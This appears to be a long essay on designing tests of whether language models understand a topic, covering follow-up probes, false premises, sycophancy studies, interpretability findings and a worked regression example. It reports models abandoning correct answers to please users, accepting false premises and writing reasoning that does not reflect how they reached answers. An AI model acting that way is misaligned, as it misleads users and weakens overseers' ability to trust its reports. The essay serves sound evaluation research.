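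The model should also identify where the analogy fails. Subtraction is exact for heights but only approximate for percentages. If wages rise by 80 per cent and prices by 50 per cent, subtraction gives a 30 per cent rise in what workers can buy, but the correct figure is 20 per cent (1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2). Higher wages can also push up prices, whereas a rising sea doesn't make the harbour sink faster. A general disclaimer such as "no analogy is perfect" should get no credit, because it applies to every analogy.

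The evaluator also needs *tempting false links* for the model to reject. A comparison between inflation and inflating a tyre is too easy. A better one is between inflation and a country changing its road signs from miles to kilometres. All the numbers go up though no town has moved, which resembles inflation. But the country converts every distance at once, so nobody gains or loses, whereas inflation hurts people on fixed pensions because their pensions don't rise with prices. Changing the signs is more like a currency reform in which new notes replace old ones at a fixed rate. To recognise this, a model has to know which feature of inflation causes harm.

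Testing a model on equal numbers of sound and false links shows whether it can tell them apart or accepts most links regardless. If it accepts nine of ten sound links and eight of ten false ones, it is accepting most links whether or not they are sound. A model that accepts eight of the sound links and one of the false ones has done much better, even though it accepted fewer sound links.

As with other kinds of question, the evaluator should search for texts that already make the comparison, knowing that a search can miss some, and should keep the probe unpublished. French once suggested asking candidates to press their palms together with the middle fingers folded down and report which of the other fingers they could not separate (the ring fingers). A person can find out by trying, but a candidate without hands could also give the answer if it had been exposed to French's paper.

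She should also pair each probe with a matching problem in a familiar setting. The sinking harbour, for example, could go with a textbook problem about wages and prices. If the model gets only the textbook problem right, that is some evidence that its understanding depends on the usual setting. Human markers should check the consequences against a key before they read the model's prose, so that good writing doesn't sway them. Automatic marking is risky here, since CREATE's judge often rejected true links even when they were simple facts.

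None of these studies has validated associative probes as a measure of understanding. French was testing for resemblance to people, CREATE measures creativity, and the analogy studies measure how well models complete or match analogies. The case for using associative probes on a technical topic is based on reasoning about what answering them requires, without data to show that they work.

Such data would not be very hard to get. Researchers could teach a new topic to two groups of students, one by drilling the standard points and the other by working through problems, and give both groups the probes. They would then check whether the probes separated the groups better than a quiz on definitions did, and whether a student's score predicted how well she later handled unfamiliar cases. For models, they could check whether probe scores predict performance on new cases after controlling for how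 many facts each model knows. Until someone does this, evaluators should report results from associative probes separately from results on direct application, and give the associative probes less weight.

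## Following up with deeper questions, false premises and pressure

An evaluator can learn more from any question by following up on the answer. Suppose a model says that unexpected inflation helps borrowers because they repay their loans in money that buys less. That is correct, but it is also a talking point that the model could be repeating. If she asks why it matters that the inflation was unexpected, the model has to explain how lenders set interest rates. A lender who expects 10 per cent inflation charges more interest to allow for it, which removes the borrower's gain.

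A *follow-up probe* is a question that an evaluator writes in response to the model's last answer, to test whether the model can defend, extend or correct it. Nobody can prepare the exact exchange in advance, although a model may have learned common answers and follow-ups from textbooks and forum threads. If each answer allows ten sensible follow-ups, four rounds allow 10,000 different conversations. A model relying on templates would need enough of them to cover a large share of these conversations without contradicting itself.

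### What an oral examination adds

Teachers do the same thing in oral examinations. A student who writes "expectations matter" in an essay may get the mark, whereas an oral examiner can ask whose expectations, and why. But the result depends more on the examiner. Candidates get different questions, a kind examiner may rephrase a question until the answer is obvious, and a confident manner can hide a weak answer. That last problem is worse with language models, which sound confident about nearly everything.

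An evaluator can reduce these problems by deciding beforehand which kinds of follow-up to use and by having two people mark the transcripts separately. She can also restart the conversation from the same answer as often as she likes. If she suspects that a question was too leading, she can go back and ask a different one, whereas a student would remember the first attempt.

### Reasons, exceptions and changed assumptions

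Asking for the reason behind a step works best when the usual account skips that step. A model that understands should add information, as the point about lenders does. A model reproducing text by rote tends to restate the original claim in new words, such as "because inflation erodes the real value of debt". As with any prose explanation, the evaluator should check whether the model's later answers are consistent with the explanation.

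The evaluator can then ask for a case where the claim fails, such as a borrower on a fixed income whose repayments take the same share of her income as before while her food costs more. A model with only the talking points will often say that "the effects depend on individual circumstances". The evaluator should then press it to say what happens to a particular borrower.

Next, she can change an assumption. Suppose the law links every loan to the price level, so that after 10 per cent inflation a debt of £1,000 becomes £1,100. The debt has the same purchasing power as before, so the borrower no longer gains. A model following the usual account may acknowledge the new law and still conclude that borrowers benefit. She can also make a change that shouldn't matter, such as having credit unions make the loans instead of banks. A model that also revises its answer in this case is probably reacting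 to any change, whether or not it matters.

### Drilling into one subject

*DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) automated a simple kind of follow-up with increasingly specialised questions. The program starts with several general questions on a subject such as medicine. When the model answers one correctly, the program picks out a concept the model mentioned, looks up a fact about it and asks about that fact. For example, if an answer about influenza mentions drugs that block the enzyme neuraminidase, the program can ask about those drugs. The first three rounds use Wikipedia summaries, the next three use the detailed parts of the articles, and later rounds use professional guidelines and research papers. Each round has 30 questions, and another language model checks whether each answer contains the fact.

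Sheppert tested five unnamed commercial models on medicine, constitutional law, ancient Rome and quantum computing. Across models and subjects, accuracy ranged from 92 to 100 per cent on general questions, from 52 to 84 per cent on textbook-level questions and from 17 to 77 per cent on professional-level questions. No model was best in all four subjects.

The overall score is the sum of the model's "survival" rates in each round. The survival rate is the product of the model's accuracies up to and including that round. A model that gets 80 per cent right in the first round and 50 per cent in each of the next two has survival rates of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, which give a score of 1.4. Questioning stops once the survival rate falls below 0.2.

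The accuracies are a safer guide than the published scores, which run from 3.45 to 7.55 but don't seem to follow this formula. The top-scoring model averaged 100, 76 and 77 per cent at the first three levels in medicine, which can't give a total much above 6. The score also depends heavily on the settings. The same model scored 2.51 with one round per level and 12.18 with five.

Automated examiners disagree too. When Sheppert had three models mark the same 100 answers, all three agreed on 77, although the ranking of the tested models stayed the same.

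The main limitation for judging understanding is that every question asks for a fact, in forms such as "What is…" or "Which…". A model that has memorized a great deal but understands little medicine could do well, and a good doctor who forgets names would do badly. An evaluator could still borrow the idea of following up on whatever concepts the model mentions, but ask how they work instead of what they are called. She would need to watch for models that keep their answers vague. Sheppert thinks it is good if a model mentions only concepts it can support, which may be right for a medical adviser, but it also gives an examiner less to ask about.

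### Questions with a false premise

The question "Why did lenders gain from the unexpected inflation?" has a premise that is normally false. A model that understands inflation should reject the premise and explain what is wrong with it. A model that relies on rote reproduction tends to explain why lenders gained, because most questions that begin with "why" have an explanation.

Models still often fail to challenge false premises. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, found that reasoning models left 26 to 42 per cent of false assumptions unchallenged in questions about health, science and general knowledge. They did only slightly better than models without extended reasoning. Their responses also varied with how strongly the question expressed the assumption, which has no bearing on whether the assumption is true.

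Baxi (2025), in *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)*, built a false premise into a five-question interview. The interviewer, GPT-5.1, asks a model to explain a concept, give a real example and add a checkable detail such as a date. It then asks the model to comment on something invented, such as the views of a non-existent "Professor Eleanor Vance". The last question tests whether the model will add its own inventions. Before the interview, the model gets a reference text with 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent cut from the end, so in the hardest version it has only what it learned in training.

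Nine models went through this interview for each of eight concepts, including natural selection, recursion and Newton's second law. Three language models scored the answers. In about 18 per cent of the interviews, the reply to the invention scored below half for accuracy.

Baxi also combined several measures into an index of robustness and concluded that spotting the invention "strongly predicts" a high score. But the correlation is −0.817, which, as the paper defines its terms, means that models with more accurate replies to the invention scored lower. One reason may be that the index divides by a quantity that includes a measure of accuracy, so greater accuracy can lower a model's score. Claude Haiku 4.5 came last, although only 1.5 per cent of its answers were fluent but inaccurate, compared with 14 per cent for the top model, o4-mini. The labels "robust" and "brittle" don't match the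 paper's own cut-offs either, so the ranking is not a sound basis for choosing a model.

The interview is a reasonable design, but knowing whether Professor Vance exists depends on memory. Someone could understand natural selection very well without knowing the name of every biologist. Baxi concedes that a model may also play along because it treats the premise as part of the task. A test of understanding should use a false premise that conflicts with the principles of the topic, so that a model can find the error by reasoning.

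To test false premises in mathematics, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, used GPT-5-mini to turn problems from 2025 competitions into plausible but false theorems, and had an International Mathematical Olympiad medallist check them. They then asked ten models to prove 504 of these theorems. GPT-5 did best but still claimed to prove 29 per cent of them. DeepSeek-V3.1 claimed to prove 70 per cent.

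The marking scheme is useful beyond mathematics. In the best response, the model shows that the statement is false and recovers the true theorem. In a weaker one, the model notices the error but can't repair it, or proves the true theorem without telling the user that anything was wrong. On the question about lenders, an evaluator could give more credit to a model that works out who did gain than to one that only doubts the premise.

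Petrov and colleagues also checked whether the models could solve the original problems. On those that required a written proof, GPT-5 accepted 47.7 per cent of the false versions when it had failed the original, and 21.5 per cent when it had solved it. Lack of ability therefore explains only some of these errors. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of accepting false versions fell by 34 percentage points when it was told to check the statement first, so it could evidently have caught many of the errors it had let through.

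An evaluator needs true premises alongside false ones, as with the sound and false links in associative probes. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods that handle false premises better tend to do worse on ordinary questions because they also reject true premises. *Euston* (2026) avoids rewarding models for rejecting everything by using 200 true and 200 false mathematical statements. Models can also have the opposite bias. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that three models tested on true and false versions of 56 theorems all judged the true versions more accurately.

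### Asking for criticism in place of agreement

A model may accept a false premise or give up a correct answer because its training favored agreeable answers over correct ones. Researchers call this tendency *sycophancy*, and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) credits earlier work with tracing it to this kind of training.

In his written dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad tried to get past the model's tendency to agree with him. He first told it he would argue that systems like it don't understand, and it replied that his view "aligns with current perspectives". He then asked it to suppress its "overtrained tendency to flatter and agree" and to offer criticism and counterexamples. GPT-4 said it would, but its next few replies were mostly tidy overviews that agreed with him, partly because he had asked it to summarise what it knew.

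Correcting the model was more informative than asking it for criticism. GPT-4 had written that the "hard problem" of consciousness raises the question of whether an AI has experiences. Harnad warned it not to confuse the problem of how to tell whether anyone else has feelings with the hard problem, which is why doing the things people do should involve feeling at all. GPT-4 agreed and restated the distinction well. But at the end of the same reply, it again described the hard problem as the question of whether an AI would have experiences, though this time it also asked why they would be necessary.

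This is only one exchange with GPT-4, an old model, but it shows why an evaluator shouldn't treat "Yes, you're right" as evidence that a model has understood a correction. She should ask a further question whose answer depends on the correction.

### How often models give way

According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, a 2023 study of ten models found that asking "are you sure?" changed their answers 46 per cent of the time on average. A figure like this includes changes both from right to wrong and from wrong to right. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) counted the two separately, using questions on mathematics and medicine. It reported "sycophancy" in about 58 per cent of cases, but as *PARROT* (2025) notes, most of those changes were corrections. Objections that cited a source caused the most changes from right to wrong. A model that can't look up the source has some reason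 to take it seriously, so changing its answer isn't always foolish.

Two small models, versions of Qwen and Llama, did much worse in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). Under pressure, they gave up 41.8 and 43.1 per cent of their correct answers, while the same pressure corrected only 12.5 and 14.0 per cent of their wrong ones. Size seems to help, since *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that larger models gave way less than smaller ones from the same family.

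Current leading models vary widely in how they respond to objections. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven of them, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, mostly with extended reasoning turned off. They compared each conversation containing an objection with a control that asked for the answer again without objecting. The control matters because models sometimes change their answers even without an objection, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in up to 26 per cent of cases on long calculations.

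Six of the models also did arithmetic problems, where Huang and Zhang could see whether the models gave up correct answers or wrong ones. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 percentage points. It seems to have reworked the problem, since only 15 per cent of its replies in the control contained written calculations, but at least 70 per cent did under four of the six polite objections. Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points, mostly without showing any work. Measuring only how often the answers changed would miss this difference.

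How often a model changes its answer also depends on the kind of objection. On moral questions, GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38 points more often than in the control when the user stated an opposing opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the answer. For Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points for an opposing opinion and 22 for mild questioning. An evaluator who tested only one kind of objection could easily get the two models' ranking wrong for the other. When challenged, models also changed their answers far more on questions where their answers had already varied between attempts. This is partly reasonable, because people who are unsure should be easier to persuade.

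Models may also need space to write before they can reconsider an answer. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that how much a model is allowed to write before answering affects whether an objection leads it to correct itself or merely give in. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges made models abandon correct short factual answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. This may be partly because recalling a fact, such as the name of a capital city, leaves a model little to rework, unlike doing a sum.

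### Objecting to wrong answers too

To separate understanding from agreeableness, an evaluator should object to correct and wrong answers in the same words. Suppose she does this with 100 of each, for three imaginary models:

| Model | Correct answers given up | Wrong answers given up |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 42 |
| B | 5 | 60 |
| C | 1 | 2 |

When challenged, Model A changes its answer whether it is right or wrong, and Model C rarely changes its answer at all. Only Model B shows that it can tell a sound answer from a faulty one, though C would look best in a test that challenged only correct answers. Sinha (2026) tested seven assistants for this selectivity in *SycoBench-600* and found that assistants willing to change their answers were not necessarily selective about when they did so.

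The questions should have more than two possible answers, because with only two, a model that abandons a wrong answer automatically picks the right one. The evaluator should also check that the model really knew the answers it abandoned. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) does this by keeping only questions that a model still answers correctly after the answer options are swapped.

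If a strong model makes too few mistakes to fill the second column, the evaluator can plant some by putting wrong answers into the transcript as if the model had written them. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 full calculations, some sound and some containing an error. Under two objections that expressed doubt without stating an answer, it corrected 57 and 38 per cent of the faulty calculations and gave up 6 and 4 per cent of the sound ones. But it corrected a wrong answer less often when a full calculation supported it than when the answer stood alone. So a model that keeps its answer may be relying on the presence of a calculation, whether or not the calculation is sound.

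Some objections should contain a good argument. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes giving way to a user who offers no new information from changing a wrong answer in response to evidence. If a user says that borrowers lose from unexpected inflation "because everything costs more", a model that understands should separate the cost of food from the burden of the debt. If the user points out that this loan rises with prices, the model should change its answer.

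### When the interviewer supplies the answer

A follow-up question can give away the point the model missed. Suppose a model overlooks loans linked to prices, and the evaluator asks, "What if the debt rose with inflation?" She has done the hardest part for it by raising the case herself. The model may then give an excellent explanation, and someone reading the transcript could easily credit it with the whole idea.

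She can track this by giving help in steps. She might begin with "Please check that", then say "Check what you assumed about the loan", and only then mention the link to prices. Her report should state how much help the model needed. A correction after the first request is largely the model's own work, as long as she makes the same request after correct answers too. Otherwise, the request itself is a hint that something is wrong.

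Another check is to give the examiner's questions, without the model's replies, to someone who doesn't know the subject. If that person can work out the answers from the questions alone, the model's answers aren't good evidence that it understood the topic.

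## Evidence from inside the model

A model that applies a rule and one that relies on templates can give the same answers to every question an evaluator asks, including follow-ups. If the evaluator can examine the models' internals, she may be able to see which method each one uses.

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by studying its weights and its *activations*, the numbers it produces while processing an input. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers, then change or delete some of them and see whether the output changes as they predicted.

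### A network that stopped memorising

The clearest case is a small network that learned *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. If the numbers run from 0 to 112, then 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than 113.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. They gave it the answers but no rule. The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

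The rise in accuracy showed that the network had found some general method, and examining its internals revealed the method. A simplified version uses a single circle with 113 evenly spaced points, one for each number. Each step round the circle is 360 ÷ 113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2. Adding the angles gives 401.4 degrees. A full turn round the circle subtracts 113, so this is the same position as 41.4 degrees, the point for 13.

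The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine and combines them using formulas from school trigonometry, such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

It then gives each possible answer *c* a score of

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers to add and *w* is the angle of one step. The right answer makes the angle zero or a whole number of turns, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

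With only this circle, 12 and 14 would score 0.998, almost as much as 13, which would score 1. The actual network used five circles, on which one step covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times the basic angle. Only the right answer scores 1 on every circle. If all five counted equally, 13 would score 5 in total, while 12 and 14 would each score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the computation. The network did no better than chance when they removed the five key frequencies (one for each circle), but slightly better than before when they removed the other 95 per cent of frequencies. This is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between the activations and a sine wave, because it shows that the network depended on the pattern.

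They also made such deletions at different points in training to track the memorised answers and the general method separately. The network first memorised the answers to the training sums, then built the general method while keeping those answers. Finally, a training rule that penalises large weights removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped only in this last phase, after the general method had formed. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to the memorised answers acting as noise that hampered the general method.

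So for a time the network contained a general method but still failed most questions that required it. An evaluator with only the test scores would have concluded that it had merely memorised the sums. That would have described its performance fairly but missed the method forming inside it.

The result doesn't show that every network learns this way. Grokking did not occur without a penalty or similar constraint, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task. A researcher can also ask all 12,769 questions in this task. Internal evidence would be more valuable for a topic such as inflation, where nobody can ask every question, but it is far harder to get.

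### Concepts, facts and principles

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use findings like this to argue that models have some forms of understanding. Like many philosophers, they think understanding consists of grasping connections, and they divide it into three tiers.

*Conceptual understanding* means connecting different appearances of the same thing. The main evidence cited for it is a *feature*, a pattern of activations that stands for something, in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. This feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge, which showed that the feature affects the output and doesn't merely accompany mentions of the bridge.

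*State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting concepts into facts and keeping track of changes. Evidence for it includes Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. A single move can flip many discs, so the list doesn't directly show who holds which square. Researchers trained a *probe*, a separate small program, to read the board from the model's activations, and it got as few as 1.7 per cent of the squares wrong. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board.

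*Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with a rule that connects them. The main example is modular addition.

The evidence for the top tier comes from a network that can only add. Beckmann and Queloz also cite specialised circuits in large models, for tasks such as planning a poem or breaking lines of text, but a circuit for one task is much less than a grasp of a subject's principles. They also warn against reading too much into Othello-GPT, since Othello is a closed game with 64 squares and no hidden information.

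### Good and bad methods side by side

A large model usually has more than one method for a task. Beckmann and Queloz describe a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from stored text to general rules, working in parallel. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, for example, one mechanism estimates the sum at about 92 while others compute the last digit, and together they produce 95.

A shallow mechanism can also override a general one. Researchers found a circuit that handles the logical form of simple arguments, but mechanisms that respond to the content can outweigh it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than one about apples being fruit. An evaluator who finds a general mechanism therefore still has to show that it produced the answers she is evaluating.

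Merullo and colleagues, whose work Beckmann and Queloz summarise, produced the most promising result for separating rote reproduction from other abilities. They distinguished weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the weights that matter for only a few inputs suppressed word-for-word recitation and answers to factual questions from memory, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer from a supplied text.

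But this doesn't divide a model into a part that understands and a part that doesn't. An economist also needs to remember facts, and a talking point that fits hundreds of discussions could well depend on the widely used weights.

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success on tests can't show whether a model relies on a few unifying principles or many shortcuts. They think people deserve more trust because people can override their shortcuts and look for simpler explanations. People can, but many exam candidates don't, and the comparison would be more convincing with evidence on how often people do.

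### Understanding as compression

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes the contrast between rules and stored answers more exact. He borrows Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if some description of it is shorter than a full list of the data and still supports good predictions. If *D* is the data, *H* is a hypothesis and *L* is length in bits, the hypothesis compresses the data when

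*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*).

The first term is the length of the hypothesis itself, and the second is the length of whatever it leaves unexplained.

A full table for addition modulo 113 has 12,769 answers of about 6.8 bits each, or roughly 87,000 bits. The expression "(a + b) % 113", which means "add, then take the remainder after dividing by 113", has 13 characters, or 104 bits at 8 bits each. Defining the symbols would add some length, but far less than the difference between the two. A system that stores the table has a "hypothesis" as long as the data, so it saves no space. Freeborn therefore treats memorisation as the limiting case of zero compression.

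A network's size doesn't indicate how much it has compressed. Nanda and colleagues' network had more than 200,000 weights both before and after grokking, enough to hold the table many times over. The procedure those weights carried out became simpler, but researchers have no agreed way to measure that in a large model.

A system can also compress the wrong regularities, as when an image classifier identifies cows by the grass behind them. Freeborn therefore requires a system's predictions to stay correct when irrelevant features change. Evaluators can test this by altering questions, without access to the weights.

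Freeborn uses the orbit of Mars to show how two systems can both predict well while only one has a compact account of why. He trained both on Tycho Brahe's observations. One fitted curves to the planet's position in the sky over time and could fill in positions between the observations. The other started from the assumption that planets move in ellipses and fitted the particular ellipse. Its estimate of the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far it departs from a circle, was 0.096, close to the modern figure of 0.093. As Freeborn acknowledges, much of the credit belongs to Kepler, whose assumptions he had built into the system.

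### Fractured understanding

Freeborn thinks most networks end up with something between a table and a theory. His *fractured understanding hypothesis* is that they often track real patterns but do so through a patchwork of methods that each work locally. He lists five forms this can take:

- The network's internal variables don't match the natural variables of the subject.
- It uses many separate methods where a few principles would do.
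- A harmless change in the input can push it from one method to another and change its answer.
- It relies on regularities that hold only in its training data.
- It mixes different factors together, so that it can't easily reuse them separately.

His explanation is that training rewards accurate predictions, and a patchwork is often the easiest way to get them. Once the patchwork predicts well enough, there is little pressure to replace it with something simpler. The modular-addition network did replace its patchwork, because a simple rule existed and the penalty on large weights favoured it.

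This is a plausible account of why a model might explain inflation well and then fail on an odd case. But Freeborn argues mainly from small networks and says his framework has yet to be applied to language models. Applying it would require asking first whether a model understands language, then whether that gives it an understanding of the world. The hypothesis is also hard to refute, because it allows exceptions and includes no measure of how fractured a model is. Freeborn accepts that much human understanding, such as knowing how to catch a ball, is piecemeal too.

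### What this adds to the argument about degrees

Both accounts fit Dennett's view that understanding comes in degrees, but they suggest a profile of abilities more than a single scale. Freeborn measures understanding by how much a system compresses and by the range of changes it can cope with, and one system could compress more while another copes with a wider range of changes. Beckmann and Queloz's tiers describe mechanisms, so the same model might apply a rule to add numbers but recall a stored answer when asked for a capital city.

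Grokking also weakens the argument for a threshold based on sudden jumps in test scores. In the modular-addition network, the general method had been developing gradually before the jump. An evaluator could still set the threshold there, since that was when the method became useful, but the jump doesn't show that anything equally sudden happened inside the network.

A critic could accept all these measurements and still deny that any of the systems understands anything. Searle would call the trigonometry another set of formal rules. A critic with a more modest objection could say that the network computes modular addition without understanding it, because it can't explain the method or use it to tell the time.

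Beckmann and Queloz consider a related objection about Othello-GPT. Jet streams appear in a climate model's calculations, but nobody says the climate model understands them. They reply that Othello-GPT represents the board in a simple form and uses it to choose moves. That is good evidence that Othello-GPT tracks the board, but the critic can still ask why tracking and using something should count as understanding it.

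### Judging the working as well as the answer

When a model writes out its reasoning steps, an evaluator can inspect them without examining the network's internals. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should assess these steps because a final answer shows little about where a model went right or wrong.

Suppose we ask two models about a loan at 5 per cent interest when inflation is also 5 per cent, and both answer that the loan costs the borrower nothing in real terms. One writes that inflation exactly offsets the interest, while the other writes that inflation always cancels the cost of borrowing. The second model would get the answer wrong if inflation were 2 per cent, but we can tell this only from its working.

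Nwadike and colleagues distinguish three ways to reach a correct answer. *Memorisation* reproduces text the model has already processed, almost word for word. *Comprehension*, in their sense, uses learned associations that hold when the wording changes, as in a question about where Sammy might go to find people, with "populated areas" among the options. *Reasoning* is a search through intermediate steps, where the results so far determine what to do next and when to stop.

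One argument is that a transformer can't carry out a search in full generality in a single pass, because it has a fixed number of layers and a search may need any number of steps. Writing down intermediate results lets the model take as many steps as the problem requires. But a model can sometimes solve a familiar problem without searching. After training on 10,000 similar arithmetic problems, it may solve the next one by association, though it would have needed to reason if it had trained on only three.

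This use of "comprehension" is much weaker than Dennett's. Nwadike and colleagues classify grokking as comprehension, which oddly puts a rule that covers every sum in the same category as a loose association between "people" and "populated areas". Beckmann and Queloz place the same rule in their highest tier, though the two papers don't disagree about what the network does. For someone trying to detect rote reproduction, the difference between a rule and a loose association matters more than whether the model wrote down its steps.

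### When the working is not how the model got there

Written reasoning has to be both *valid* and *faithful*. It is valid if the steps are correct and support the answer, and faithful if they reflect the computation that produced the answer. These are separate properties, since a valid proof can be unfaithful if the model would have given the same answer without it, and a bad argument can be faithful if it led the model to its mistake.

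Faithfulness is harder to establish. A model could add 36 and 59 by the parallel routes described above, then explain that it added 6 and 9 and carried the 1. The explanation would correctly describe a way to add the numbers, but not the way the model did it. Models learn from many worked solutions, so they can write out the expected steps for a familiar problem whether or not they used them.

An evaluator can test whether a model's answer depends on its written working by changing a step. In the driving puzzle, the correct working divides 120 kilometres by three hours to get 40. If she changes "three hours" to "four hours" and lets the model continue, a model that relies on the text should answer 30. If it still answers 40, the number probably didn't come from the written working, although the model may have corrected the error without mentioning it. Testing several less obvious changes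 would give a clearer result.

Written reasoning often contributes to the answer. In the chess study, GPT-5 made far fewer illegal moves in strange positions when it could reason for longer. This shows that the extra text helped, but text can help without accurately describing the model's computation.

The evidence may also get worse as models change. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the *monitorability* of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had decreased, meaning that its written reasoning had become a less useful guide to what the model was doing. A method of reading one model's reasoning may therefore work less well on its successor, though the decrease doesn't make any particular explanation false.

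### What an outside evaluator can do

Most evaluators can't look inside the leading models, because developers rarely release their weights. Beckmann and Queloz note that OpenAI hasn't even disclosed the architecture of GPT-4 or GPT-5, and much of the work they cite on Claude comes from Anthropic. Outsiders can study models with public weights, but their findings may not hold for a different model that gives similar answers.

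Researchers often find features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to separate overlapping patterns of activations. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge a dispute over whether the patterns it finds are always the model's own features or sometimes artefacts of the method.

None of these studies offers an internal measure of whether a model understands a whole technical topic. Researchers knew what to look for in Othello-GPT because every square is black, white or empty, but nobody has a similar list of what a model should represent if it understands inflation.

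With access to the weights, an evaluator could test whether a model distinguishes higher wages from greater purchasing power. She might write short stories in which prices and a worker's wages change by different amounts, then train a probe to predict from the model's activations whether the worker can buy more than before. She would have to try the probe on new wordings, in case it had only learned to detect words like "expensive". If altering the activation pattern the probe found also changed the model's advice on whether the worker could afford a higher rent, that would be good evidence that the model tracks purchasing power and uses it. Testing whether it understands expectations or interest rates would take further experiments.

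## A worked test of one topic

Most evaluators can't examine a model's activations, so they need a test that combines questions, follow-ups and comparisons. Regression to the mean is a good topic for an example because, unlike inflation, it allows questions with exact numerical answers, and because people who use statistics at work still get it wrong. The models, people and scores in the example are invented, but the published studies are real.

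### How regression to the mean works

*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of people or things with extreme results on one measurement to have less extreme results, on average, on another. Suppose pupils sit two tests, and the scores on each have an average of 100 and the same spread. The *correlation* between the tests, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely the two sets of scores go together, is 0.6. If the relation is a straight line, the prediction for a pupil who scored 130 on the first test is

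100 + 0.6 × (130 − 100) = 118.

In the simplest explanation, a score is ability plus luck, and luck on one test is unrelated to luck on the other. A correlation of 0.6 then means that ability accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in scores and luck for the rest. On average, pupils who score 130 have 18 points of extra ability and 12 points of good luck. They keep the extra ability on the second test, but their luck averages zero.

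The scores as a whole are as spread out on the second test as on the first. If the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 on the first test, the predictions for the second have a standard deviation of only 9. But pupils' actual scores vary around their predictions with a standard deviation of 12, so the standard deviation on the second test is √(9² + 12²) = 15. The second test has as many extreme scores as the first, but some of them come from different pupils.

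When the two measurements have different spreads, the formula also includes the ratio of their standard deviations. Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello (2026), in *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, use heights as an example, with standard deviations of 2 inches for parents and 2.8 for children and a correlation of 0.5. Each extra inch in a parent then predicts 0.5 × 2.8 ÷ 2 = 0.7 inches in the child. If a parent is 2 inches (one standard deviation) above average, the child's predicted height is 1.4 inches (half a standard deviation) above average.

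### What the model has probably read

Before writing any questions, the evaluator should list the talking points, so that she can recognise them in the answers:

- Francis Galton found in the nineteenth century that very tall parents had children who were, on average, shorter than they were.
- A flight instructor told the psychologist Daniel Kahneman that cadets got worse after praise and better after shouting. Most had simply had an unusually good or bad flight and then a more typical one.
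- Athletes often do worse after appearing on a magazine cover, film sequels disappoint, and a lower blood pressure reading usually follows a very high one. *Implementation Science Workshop* gives all three examples.
- Without a comparison group, it is easy to mistake regression for the effect of a treatment, as *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns.

Questions that ask a model to recognise the regression fallacy in a short story are also familiar material. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* (2024) already tested GPT-4o on 35 questions about the fallacy.

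The evaluator should mark explanations separately from numerical answers. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, describe how Isaac Newton correctly worked out which of three dice outcomes was most likely, then gave a reason that would have produced wrong answers to slightly different problems. Kellen and Spektor (2026), in *Scientific Misunderstanding*, reply that the episode shows only that a correct calculation can accompany a faulty explanation. That possibility is still a good reason to check both.

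### Questions with numerical answers

The evaluator can alter the usual case by making the correlation negative, as in this question: "A typing course scores students for speed and for accuracy. Both sets of scores have an average of 100 and the same spread. Faster typists tend to make more mistakes, so the correlation is −0.5. What accuracy score would you predict for a student who scores 130 for speed?"

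The answer is 100 − 0.5 × 30 = 85. A model that has learned only that the second score lies between the first score and the average will probably predict 115, which would be right if the correlation were +0.5. The correct prediction is still closer to the average than 130 is, but it is below the average.

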